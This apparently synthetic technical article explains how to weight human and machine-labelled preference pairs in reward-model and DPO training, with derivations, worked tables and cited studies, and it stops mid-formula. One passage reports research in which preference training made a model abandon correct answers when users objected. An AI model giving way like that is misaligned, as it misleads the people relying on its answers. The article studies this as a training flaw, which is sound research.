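# Weighting human and machine-generated preference pairs in learning from feedback

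## Preference pairs from people and from machines, and what a weight does

Developers usually train a large language model first to predict text, then on example answers, and then, in many recipes, on comparisons between answers. A preference pair is one such comparison. It consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that records which response is better. The label comes from a person in a human pair and from a model or an automatic rule in a machine pair.

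Developers have mixed human and machine-generated preference pairs since at least 2022. A reward model learns from such pairs to give each response a score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case in which Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on helpfulness labels from people and harmlessness labels from a language model. Machine labels are far cheaper than human ones and have since replaced them in much of this work. In *Lecture 6* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert observes that most modern uses of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs without a separate reward model, rely on labels from a strong model.

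A developer with a thousand human pairs and twenty thousand machine pairs has to decide how much each kind should count. The simplest tool is a source weight, a number that multiplies the training loss of every pair from one source, but its effect is easy to misjudge.

### Where the labels come from

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how annotators for Meta's Llama 3 compared responses from two different models and rated how strongly they preferred one, on four levels from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta trained on the pairs in the top two levels and discarded pairs with similar responses. Other projects ask several people about the same pair. For the open dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators judged each pair independently, and the dataset's makers averaged the three judgments that agreed most and rounded the result.

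A human correction is a human pair that arises when someone rewrites a response or overturns a machine's ranking, so that the corrected version becomes the preferred one. Llama 3's annotators could edit the response they had just picked, which gave some prompts three responses, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) explains that an annotator's choice between two texts may be shaky if both are plausible, whereas a translator who corrects a text writes the new version knowing that it should be better, so the direction of the preference is reliable by construction. A text the editor leaves alone yields no comparison, which was the case for 5,263 of the 9,290 translations in the English–Russian data that Berger and colleagues used.

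Machine pairs arise in at least four ways.

- A separate judge, meaning a language model that ranks responses, compares the candidates. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, started from 271,000 prompts. Strong models wrote the responses, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored them, and the highest-scoring response became the preferred member of a pair with a lower-scoring one. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, put the cost of the scoring at about 10,000 US dollars.
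- In self-ranking, the judge is the model in training or an earlier version of it. The method in *SERL* (2025) has one model write several responses and then compare them two at a time; a response's win rate becomes its reward. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents, with the current model comparing its own attempts at a task when the software tests gave those attempts the same result.
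- A reward model scores both responses, and the higher score wins. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) puts people, reward models and language models into the same notation, a function that returns 1, −1 or 0 according to which response the annotator prefers, if either. Scores can also vet labels that already exist. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs, used 26 million, and kept a pair without relabelling it when their reward model was confident enough of its label.
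- A rule assigns the label without anyone, or anything, reading the responses. Geng and colleagues paired answers from a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters with answers from its 1.5-billion sibling and always marked the larger model's answer as better. A model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3 on average across eleven benchmarks.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, found that rule-labelled and judge-labelled pairs brought different gains, and the developers used both. The distinction between human and machine labels is not always clear. The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 could consult search engines and language models as long as they made the final decision themselves, and Liu and colleagues count the result as human annotation. Their machine labels came from language models prompted with similar human-labelled examples. A provenance tag, a stored field that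 records who or what produced and ranked a pair, would have to be quite detailed to capture this.

### From a label to a change in the model

Training needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It holds that the probability that response $A$ beats response $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

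Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of response $A$ to that prompt, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a lead of two gives it 88%.

A reward model starts with poor scores and improves them by lowering a loss. For one pair the loss is

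$$\ell_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the response with the winning label, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $\phi$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the reward model. If the model already scores the winner two points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the winner two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores toward the labelled order. In the older procedure a second stage follows: the language model practises by reinforcement learning, earning high scores from the reward model and paying a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

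Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They began with that same goal, high reward minus a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, and wrote down its exact solution. The best language model $\pi$ takes the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Let $\rho(x,y)$ be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the best model's divided by the starting model's. Solving for the reward then gives

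$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \big( Z(x)\, \rho(x,y) \big)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute. But both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the DPO loss for a pair:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

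Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the language model, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is that probability divided by the starting model's. The first ratio measures how much more likely the winner has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the loser. The loss falls as the first ratio grows relative to the second.

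The gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that a pair asks for, has a simple form. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y)$, the reward implied by the language model. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

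The term in square brackets makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The factor in front of it is near 0 when the model already ranks the pair in the labelled order by a wide margin, and near 1 when the model ranks it in the opposite order by a wide margin. So DPO weights pairs even before anyone assigns a weight to their source.

### What a source weight changes

Let $H$ be the set of human pairs and $M$ the set of machine pairs, and let $\ell_i$ be either of the two losses for pair $i$. With one source weight for each set, the combined loss is

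$$\mathcal{L} = w_H \sum_{i \in H} \ell_i + w_M \sum_{i \in M} \ell_i$$

Suppose $w_H = 1$ and $w_M = 0.2$. Each machine pair's gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to a fifth of its length, so five identical machine pairs contribute as much as one would at full weight. The weight does not change the label, so a wrong label still contributes a gradient in the wrong direction, though a smaller one. A weight of 0.2 also does not mean that the label has a 20% chance of being right.

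DPO also multiplies each pair by a factor that depends on how the model currently orders it, so a human pair with five times the source weight of a machine pair doesn't always count five times as much. If the model already orders a human pair correctly by three points of implied reward, that pair's factor is 0.05. If the model orders a machine pair incorrectly by one point, the factor is 0.73, or 0.15 after the source weight of 0.2. The machine pair's multiplier is then three times as large as the human pair's, despite its lower source weight.

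Multiplying the DPO loss by a weight is an established technique. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes Weighted Preference Optimization, a 2024 method that uses the current model to compute a weight for each pair, giving more influence to pairs that are more compatible with that model. A source weight is cruder because it is a constant that depends only on where the label came from.

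The weight per pair is also a different quantity from the share of the signal, which is a source's number of pairs times its weight, divided by the same total over all sources. With 1,000 human pairs at weight 1 and 20,000 machine pairs at weight 0.2, the machine's share is

$$\frac{20{,}000 \times 0.2}{1{,}000 \times 1 + 20{,}000 \times 0.2} = \frac{4{,}000}{5{,}000} = 80\%$$

Giving machine pairs a weight of 0.2 can leave one mix mostly machine-generated by total weight and make another mostly human. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), on image generators, uses 1,250 human pairs and 3,750 machine pairs. In the table, both mixes use a plain source weight, with human pairs weighted at 1.

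| Human pairs | Machine pairs | Machine weight | Machine share of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 1,250 | 3,750 | 1 | 75% |
| 1,250 | 3,750 | 0.2 | 37.5% |

This assumes that training samples every pair equally often. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* instead fills each batch with equal numbers of pairs from the two sources. Under a plain weighted loss, that sampling would cancel the difference in dataset size, and machine pairs with a weight of 0.2 would contribute about 17% of the signal. Readers can therefore learn little from a reported weight without knowing the number of pairs from each source and the sampling scheme.

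The share matters most where the sources disagree. Imagine that people and a judge both label the same comparison many times. People pick response $A$ with probability $p_H$, the judge picks it with probability $p_M$, and the machine's share of the signal is $s$. Setting the derivative of the weighted loss to zero gives the probability on which a sufficiently flexible model will settle:

$$\hat p = s\,p_M + (1-s)\,p_H$$

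Suppose 70% of people prefer a short answer, but the machine judge favors longer answers and picks the short one only 10% of the time. At a machine share of 80%, the model learns that the short answer wins 22% of the time. The model will favor the short answer, as most people do, only if the machine's share is below a third. With 1,000 human pairs and 20,000 machine pairs, that requires a weight below 0.025 on each machine pair. The formula is an idealization because real datasets seldom contain the same comparison twice, but machine labels shift what the model learns in the same way across similar comparisons.

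### Noise and bias

The harm from a large share of machine-generated pairs depends on the kind of mistakes the machine makes. Noise is labelling error that varies at random and averages out over many pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons they had made three days earlier, without seeing their first answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each person had a settled preference, and their answers reversed it independently and equally often in each session, that figure implies a flip rate (the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the true preference) of 20%. Such errors make a preference look weaker but don't reverse it. At this flip rate, a response that truly wins 70% of the time appears to win 62%. Combining independent labels reduces the error rate to about 10% for a majority of three and about 6% for a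 majority of five.

Bias is labelling error that leans the same way each time and does not average out. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced a case in OLMo 3, whose DPO data held 125,000 pairs labelled by the larger-model rule, 125,000 labelled with a GPT-4.1 judge and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. They asked the model factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards. Almost nothing in the data showed a user objecting to a fact, and Blank and colleagues found no example of the model giving way. But the larger model behind the rule-labelled pairs gave way to such objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the rule always marked the larger model's response as preferred.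 Training on the rule-labelled pairs alone produced a switching rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the same labels were reversed.

More data of the same kind would not have helped, and Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove why for any trait that has no bearing on quality. Suppose that the model whose answers always win uses bullet points with probability $p_c$, and the model whose answers always lose uses them with probability $p_r$. Someone who guesses the label from the bullet points alone will then be right with probability

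$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

With rates of 80% and 30%, that is 75%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so the shortcut works as well with a million pairs as with a thousand.

Judges tend to favour whichever response comes first. Liu and colleagues shuffled the order of the two responses, which turns this bias into random noise. A bias towards long answers has no such simple fix. Human labels, including corrections, can also be biased. *StalePO* (2026) compares human corrections of English–Hindi machine translations with the output of the old system that the translators were correcting and with that of a newer model. The mean edit rate between the old output and the corrected text was 0.43, against 0.52 for the newer model's output, because the translators had kept much of the old wording.

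A source weight scales noise and bias alike. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, warn that adding a few human pairs to many machine pairs does not in general correct the machine's biases. Likewise, in the averaging formula, the bias shrinks as the machine's share falls but reaches zero only when that share is zero.

Developers and researchers have five main responses to this. Some give all machine pairs the same fixed weight, lower than that of human pairs. Others give machine pairs full weight, because they think good judges and large numbers of pairs make a discount unnecessary or wasteful. A third approach is to weight each comparison separately. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps a weight of exactly 1 for labels that match the model's preference and adjusts only those that conflict with it.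 Xia and colleagues instead use the human pairs to measure the bias in the machine's labels, and subtract it from the loss. The fifth is selective human labelling, which leaves most comparisons to the machine and sends people only the ones where their judgment is most needed.

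## Giving machine pairs a fixed lower weight

A fixed discount on machine pairs is easy to apply because the developer needs to know only which source each pair came from and can choose the weight before training starts. The reason to discount machine pairs is that adding more of them averages out the machine's noise but not its bias, and dilutes the human pairs, the only data that counteract that bias. If every pair has the same weight and the developer keeps adding machine pairs, the model ends up about as good as if it had been trained on the machine's labels alone, and the human pairs, which cost far more, add almost nothing.

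*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) formalizes this argument. It studies models that learn from a small "real" dataset and a larger, cheaper "surrogate" one, such as the output of a generative model. When the aim is to learn what people prefer, human pairs are the real data and machine pairs are the surrogate data.

### The best weight in a simple model

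The simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose a developer wants to learn one number, such as how strongly people prefer short answers to long ones. Each of $n$ human pairs supplies a measurement equal to the true number plus random noise with variance $s^2$. Each of $m$ machine pairs supplies a measurement with the same amount of noise and a constant error $b$, the machine's bias. The developer takes a weighted average in which a human pair counts once and a machine pair counts $w$ times. The machine's share of the signal is then

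$$\alpha = \frac{wm}{n + wm}$$

and the expected squared error of the average is

$$E(\alpha) = \alpha^2 b^2 + s^2\left(\frac{\alpha^2}{m} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n}\right)$$

The term $\alpha^2 b^2$ is the error from bias, and the rest is noise. If all pairs have equal weight, adding machine pairs pushes $\alpha$ towards 1 and the noise towards zero. The error therefore approaches $b^2$, the same as with unlimited machine pairs and no human ones.

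The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero:

$$\alpha\left(b^2 + \frac{s^2}{m}\right) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{s^2}{n}$$

Since $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ equals $wm/n$, the number of human pairs cancels, and the best weight is

$$w^* = \frac{1}{1 + m b^2/s^2}$$

An unbiased machine pair deserves full weight. A biased one deserves less, and the discount grows with the number of machine pairs, because they all repeat the same error. Multiplying the weight by $m$ gives the value of the whole machine dataset, measured in human pairs:

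$$m w^* = \frac{m}{1 + m b^2/s^2} < \frac{s^2}{b^2}$$

At the best weight $w^*$, the expected error is $s^2/(n + m w^*)$, which is what the developer would get from $n + m w^*$ human pairs and no machine pairs. The machine pairs are therefore worth $m w^*$ human pairs, which is at most $s^2/b^2$ however many machine pairs the developer collects.

The table gives the expected squared error for a large bias and a small one, with 1,000 human pairs, 20,000 machine pairs and a noise variance of 1.

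| Weight on each machine pair | Machine share of the signal | Error if $b = 0.1$ | Error if $b = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human pairs alone) | 0% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.005 | 9% | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 0.0028 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.0065 | 0.00014 |
| 0.33 | 87% | 0.0076 | 0.00013 |
| 1 (equal weights) | 95% | 0.0091 | 0.00014 |

With a bias of 0.1, the ceiling is 100 human pairs, and the best weight is about 0.005. Equal weighting makes the error nine times as large as with human pairs alone, and a weight of 0.2 makes it more than six times as large. With a bias of 0.01, the ceiling is 10,000 human pairs, and the best weight is about 0.33. Weights of 0.2 and 1 do almost as well, and all three cut the error to about a seventh of the error with human pairs alone.

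In this model, any weight between zero and the best one improves on using human pairs alone, but a weight that is far too high can do worse. That favours a low weight when the developer doesn't know how biased the machine is. However, a very low weight can lose most of the benefit of good machine data. At a bias of 0.01, a weight of 0.005 gives six times the error of a weight of 0.33.

A good weight also doesn't carry over from one dataset to another. If the bias is about 0.014, the best weight is 0.2 with 20,000 machine pairs but about 0.024 with 200,000 pairs from the same machine. The weight is "fixed" in that every machine pair gets the same one, but a developer who enlarges the dataset has to set it again.

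Biases of 0.1 and 0.01 can be expressed as differences in how often people and the machine judge choose a response. A yes-or-no label has a variance of about 0.25 when opinion is evenly divided. If the judge's rate of choosing one kind of response differs from people's by 5 percentage points, the ceiling is 0.25/0.0025, or 100 human pairs. A difference of half a point raises it to 10,000. In the earlier example, 70% of people preferred the short answer but the judge chose it only 10% of the time. The ceiling for that question is about 0.6, so any number of machine labels on it is worth less than one human label.

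A model learns many things at once, however, and a source weight applies to all of them. Suppose the machine has no bias about factual accuracy and a bias of 0.1 about length, and the developer cares equally about both. With the same numbers of pairs as before, the best single weight is about 0.01. The error on accuracy is then 0.0007, about fifteen times the error at full weight. The low weight limits the effect of the machine's bias toward long answers, but it also discards most of the machine's reliable judgments about facts. This is the main weakness of the approach even in theory, and it is why some researchers weight each comparison separately.

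The best weight is never exactly zero, even for surrogate data unrelated to the real data. Jain and colleagues trace this to Stein's paradox, a classical result in statistics. When estimating three or more averages together, pulling the estimates a carefully chosen distance towards an arbitrary point reduces the expected total error. Here, the weight sets how far the estimates move towards a point supplied by the surrogate data.

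All of this is an illustration, not a model of DPO. The DPO loss is not a squared error, its built-in factor changes as the model learns, and in a large network a weight may have much less effect than the formula implies.

### Tests on trained models

For models that learn more than an average, Jain and colleagues propose an approximate formula of the same shape, which they call a scaling law:

$$R(\alpha) - R_* \approx \alpha^2 E_S(\infty) + \Big[\alpha^2\big(E_S(m) - E_S(\infty)\big)^{1/\beta} + (1-\alpha)^2 E_R(n)^{1/\beta}\Big]^{\beta}$$

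$R(\alpha)$ is the test error on real data when surrogate data have a share $\alpha$ of the signal, and $R_*$ is the lowest achievable error. $E_R(n)$ is the error above $R_*$ after training on $n$ real examples alone. $E_S(m)$ is the same quantity for $m$ surrogate examples alone, and $E_S(\infty)$ is the part that no amount of surrogate data removes. The exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly error falls as data accumulate. When $\beta$ is 1, the law has the same form as the averaging formula, with $E_S(\infty)$ in place of $b^2$.

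The law is useful because a developer can estimate every term using only models trained on one source at a time, then predict the error of a mixture without training on it.

In one test, Jain and colleagues used IMDB film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, as the real data, and film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads as the surrogate data. They converted each review into 884 numbers, trained small classifiers with many different weights, and averaged ten runs of each. With a small neural network and Rotten Tomatoes as the surrogate, the weighted mixtures consistently had lower test error than either source alone. At the best weight, adding reviews from either source reduced the error further. Without weights, adding more Rotten Tomatoes reviews could make the classifier worse. The law predicted reasonably well how the error changed with the weight.

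Guessing a source's bias from its apparent similarity to the target data can be misleading. For a logistic regression classifier, the fitted values imply that unlimited Rotten Tomatoes reviews would leave the error 0.148 above the minimum, compared with 0.101 for book reviews, even though Rotten Tomatoes, like the target source, is a film site.

An experiment on photographs comes closer to machine labelling. The real data were 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. The surrogate data were 50,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has entirely different classes, so Jain and colleagues had a model assign each image to one of the original ten. Many of these labels could not have been correct, yet the law still predicted the error of models trained on the mixtures well. These results broadly support the argument, but all the models were small, and none of them learned from preference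 pairs.

### Tuning the weight on held-out human pairs

A developer doesn't know the machine's bias in advance and needs human labels to find it. The most direct method is to keep some human pairs out of training, train one model at each of several weights, and choose the weight whose model best predicts the held-out pairs. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, this procedure picked nearly the best weight. They also proved that it works for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, when the datasets are large.

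Searching over evenly spaced shares of the signal works better than searching over evenly spaced weights. In the worked example, the best weight was 0.005 or 0.33, depending on the bias. A search over weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on would miss 0.005. The corresponding shares are 9% and 87%, and a search in steps of ten percentage points comes close to both.

There is also a shortcut that needs fewer runs. For smooth losses, and models with few parameters relative to the amount of data, Jain and colleagues show that the best surrogate share is approximately

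$$\alpha^* = \frac{E_R(n)}{E_R(n) + E_S(m)}$$

The developer trains one model on human pairs and another on machine pairs, measures each model's excess error (how far it falls short of the best achievable result), and divides the signal in inverse proportion to these errors. If the human-only model has an excess error of 0.02 and the machine-only model 0.06, machine pairs should get a quarter of the signal. The developer can't observe the best achievable result directly, so Jain and colleagues estimate it by training on real datasets of increasing size and extrapolating from the results.

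A developer with few human pairs can hold out only a small number for comparing weights. With 200 held-out pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so the developer can't reliably detect a one-point difference between two weights. Testing every model on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Holding out 200 of 1,000 human pairs also removes a fifth of the human data from training, at least until the developer has chosen a weight and can retrain on all of it.

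The check also can't detect problems in situations that the held-out pairs don't contain. It would have missed the habit of giving way to users that Blank and colleagues traced in OLMo 3, unless some held-out prompts showed a user objecting to a correct answer.

A formula can't safely replace this kind of tuning. *Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2026) derives the best ratio of synthetic to real data from the distance between the two sources and the variance of the data. Its experiments support the general prediction. A model learned to outline multiple sclerosis lesions from 100 real brain scans plus a varying amount of synthetic images. The model's error fell at first and then rose as the synthetic share grew, and the curve was sharper when the synthetic images were less realistic. But the exact ratio the formula gives depends on an arbitrary choice of units. For one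 image dataset, it gave 1.958 with the original pixel values, close to the observed best ratio of 2, but 0.12 after the pixels were rescaled to a variance of 1.

### Why the best weight can tend to zero

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines the same weighting scheme and seems to reach the opposite conclusion. "Model collapse" usually means that models get worse when trained on the output of other models. In this paper, it means only that the model stops improving as the dataset grows, because part of the data follows the wrong rule.

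Their theory concerns linear regression, with real and synthetic labels generated by slightly different rules. Let $c^2$ measure the difference between the rules, and let $p$ be the fraction of examples that are synthetic. Without weights, and with many more examples than parameters, the error is approximately

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{N} + p^2 c^2$$

where $N$ is the total number of examples, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ is the label noise. More data shrink the first term but not the second. Dohmatob and colleagues stress that collapse can occur when only 1% of the data are synthetic. That is true, but at 1% the floor is $c^2/10{,}000$, which becomes noticeable only after the rest of the error has fallen to a similar size.

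Dohmatob and colleagues then apply a weight to each source, as Jain and colleagues do. As the datasets grow, the best weight on synthetic data tends to zero, and any fixed share above zero leaves an error that more data can't remove. In a simulation with 10,000 real examples and 100 parameters, the best choice was to discard the synthetic data almost entirely. Dohmatob and colleagues also trained small language models on mixtures of children's stories and imitations written by GPT-2. Even moderate amounts of imitation slowed the improvement from extra training data. They predict that this improvement would eventually plateau, but did not observe a plateau in the experiment.

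The ceiling $s^2/b^2$ reconciles the two papers. With a bias of 0.1 and unlimited machine pairs, the machine dataset is equivalent to 100 human pairs. Its best share of the signal is 9% alongside 1,000 human pairs, 1% alongside 10,000, and 0.1% alongside 100,000. The best share tends to zero because the human dataset grows while the value of the machine dataset stays fixed. With a bias of 0.01, the share also tends to zero, but later, and the best shares for the same three human datasets are 91%, 50% and 9%.

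Dohmatob and colleagues let real and synthetic data grow together, so the amount of real data eventually exceeds any fixed limit. Shidani and colleagues find a milder version of the same trend. The best amount of synthetic data grows as roughly the three-quarter power of the amount of real data, so the best ratio of synthetic to real data declines slowly.

In many preference datasets, however, the number of human pairs stays in the thousands because they are expensive, while the number of machine pairs keeps growing. The best weight per machine pair then still tends to zero, but the best machine share settles at a level above zero that depends on how the ceiling compares with the number of human pairs. A developer with 1,000 human pairs and a good judge has little reason to discard the machine pairs, while a developer with 100,000 human pairs and a poor judge has little reason to keep them.

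### Extra weight for human corrections

So far every human pair has counted the same, but corrections may deserve more weight than the others. A correction marks something a model did that a person found wrong, while an ordinary human pair may only confirm a preference the model already has. Corrections are also rare, so they can have little effect on a loss that counts every example equally.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to robotics. People watched a simulated robot arm through a web browser and took control with a smartphone when it got into difficulty. They tended to step in where the task required a precise sequence of movements, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine. The trained robot was also most likely to fail at these points, so the timing of an intervention revealed an error and the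 person's actions showed how to avoid it.

The training method stored human-controlled and robot-controlled steps separately and drew equal numbers from each. If people controlled the arm for a tenth of the steps, each of those steps would count nine times as much as a robot step. The method kept the robot's own steps because training without them can change the robot's behaviour enough to cause new mistakes. On both tasks they tried, Mandlekar and colleagues got better results from this data than from the same amount of ordinary human demonstration.

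*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sirius, a system that gave a high weight to human interventions and a low weight to the robot's actions just before them, because those actions had prompted the person to step in. Sirius raised success rates over the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. But both robot systems learned by imitation, where a low weight on a bad action only makes the robot copy it less, whereas training on a preference pair also pushes the model away from the rejected response.

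Berger and colleagues measured what that push adds. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, on the English–Russian data mentioned earlier and on 7,000 English–German translations with their human corrections. Supervised training taught the model to reproduce only the corrected text. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, used both versions and aimed for a fixed gap between their probabilities, whereas DPO always rewards a wider gap. Berger and colleagues also tried a loss that combines the two methods, and supervised training followed by either IPO or the combined loss.

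The table shows the quality of the resulting translations, scored by the automatic evaluator XCOMET-XXL, and how often the model gave the corrected version a higher average probability than the faulty one on test data.

| Training | Quality, German | Quality, Russian | Favours correction, German | Favours correction, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 | 58% | 59% |
| Supervised | 97.0 | 93.6 | 62% | 57% |
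| IPO | 97.2 | 72.9 | 68% | 62% |
| Combined loss | 97.5 | 93.7 | 68% | 62% |
| Supervised, then IPO | 97.5 | 94.4 | 70% | 63% |
| Supervised, then combined loss | 97.6 | 94.8 | 69% | 68% |

Supervised training produced most of the improvement, especially in Russian, where the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text. But it did little to teach the model to prefer corrected translations to faulty ones. The two versions of a sentence are so similar that raising the probability of the correction also raised the probability of the faulty translation, and in Russian the faulty translation gained more. A developer who gives extra weight to corrected texts but drops the rejected ones may therefore reinforce the errors that people fixed.

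The study gives no figure for how much extra weight a correction deserves, because it had no machine-labelled comparisons to compare with the corrections. The faulty texts also came from other translation systems, not from Tower-Base. The argument that a correction exposes a flaw in the model applies most clearly when that model wrote the rejected response.

DPO does not give corrections extra weight at the start of training. Before training changes the model, the implied reward of every response is zero, so each pair has the same built-in factor of 0.5, whether or not the model favours the wrong response. An explicit weight can emphasise corrections from the first step. But people make corrections where a model fails, so corrections are not a fair sample of what users ask, and a large weight on them tilts training towards hard cases. The developer still needs enough ordinary data to keep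 the model's behaviour steady elsewhere. Mandlekar and colleagues used the robot's own steps for this purpose.

### Changing the weight during training

A constant weight also assumes that the machine's bias stays the same during training. If the labels come from the model being trained, its bias may shrink as it learns from human pairs, and the formula for $w^*$ then gives a rising weight. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses such a schedule in its method, SSPO, which learns from a few labelled pairs and many single responses that have no preference labels.

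SSPO's machine labels therefore apply to single responses rather than pairs. A response's score is the average log-probability the model gives to its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. SSPO finds the threshold that best separates the scores of winning and losing responses in the labelled pairs. It then labels a single response "winner" if its score is above the threshold and "loser" if it is below. The loss treats each single response as if it were paired with an imaginary response that scored exactly at the threshold.

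Let $L_P$ be the average loss over the $n_P$ labelled pairs and $L_U$ the average loss over the $n_U$ single responses. The training loss at step $\tau$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma L_P + (1-\gamma) L_U, \qquad \gamma = \max\left\{\frac{n_P}{n_P + n_U},\; e^{-\lambda\tau}\right\}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the speed of the decay. Training begins with nearly all the weight on the labelled pairs, and that weight decays until it reaches the floor $n_P/(n_P+n_U)$. At the floor, the schedule gives every example the same weight, $1/(n_P+n_U)$. A separate setting, 0.5 by default, then scales down the loss on each single response. The schedule thus moves from ignoring machine labels to pooling them equally with the rest, which the averaging model would recommend only if their bias had vanished by then. A model that learns from its own labels may instead entrench its errors.

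In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues used 611 pairs, or 1% of the UltraFeedback dataset. They treat its labels as human, although GPT-4 assigned them. They added 20,786 single responses, which puts the floor at 2.9%. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares responses and the score is adjusted for their length. SSPO reached a win rate of 26.7%, against 18.2% for the best rival method trained on the same 611 pairs. With 6,113 pairs it reached 30.0%, against 19.1%. On Llama 3 with 611 pairs, however, SSPO scored 14.8% and the best rival 14.9%.

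On Mistral, a fixed discount achieved nearly all of the schedule's gain. A constant $\gamma$ of 0.5 gave 26.0% with 611 pairs and 29.3% with 6,113, both less than a point below the schedule. With 611 pairs, that constant gives a single response about 3% of the weight of a labelled pair, before the default scaling.

The win rate was still 27.5% with a much higher weight on the machine labels. In that run, which used 6,113 pairs, a constant $\gamma$ of 0.1 gave each single response about 2.6 times the weight of a labelled pair, again before scaling. Most of SSPO's advantage over the other methods on Mistral seems to come from the additional responses and the way it labels them, and the choice of weight seems to add a few points at most.

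## Giving machine pairs full weight

In the averaging model, a machine pair with no bias should get the same weight as a human pair. Developers who give machine pairs full weight are betting that good machine judges are nearly unbiased, and that human raters are more biased than developers who discount machine pairs assume.

The most obvious argument is that machine pairs cost less. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that a label cost 6 US cents from GPT-4 and 67 cents from a commercial annotation service. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put a human pair at about $1.30 and a machine pair at one or two cents, which includes writing the prompt and both responses. Machine judges are also consistent. When Banerjee and colleagues had a judge compare the same two responses 32 times, in random order, about 90% of its votes matched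 its majority verdict. People who repeated their comparisons after three days in the earlier experiment matched their first answers 68% of the time.

A judge also works from written instructions, which a developer can read and change. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) argues that a short list of principles makes the goals of training clear, whereas nobody can take in tens of thousands of human labels. If the goals change, the developer can rewrite the principles and relabel every pair. Human raters also respond to style, including length. In the Google study by Lee and Phatale's team, raters preferred two trained models' summaries to the starting model's 71% and 73% of the time. But the trained models' summaries were more than a fifth longer, and adjusting for length cut those rates to 59% and 61%.

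The consistency argument has a limit, which the averaging model makes precise. Let $s_H^2$ be the noise variance of a human pair and $s_M^2$ that of a machine pair. With $m$ machine pairs and a machine bias of $b$, the best weight becomes

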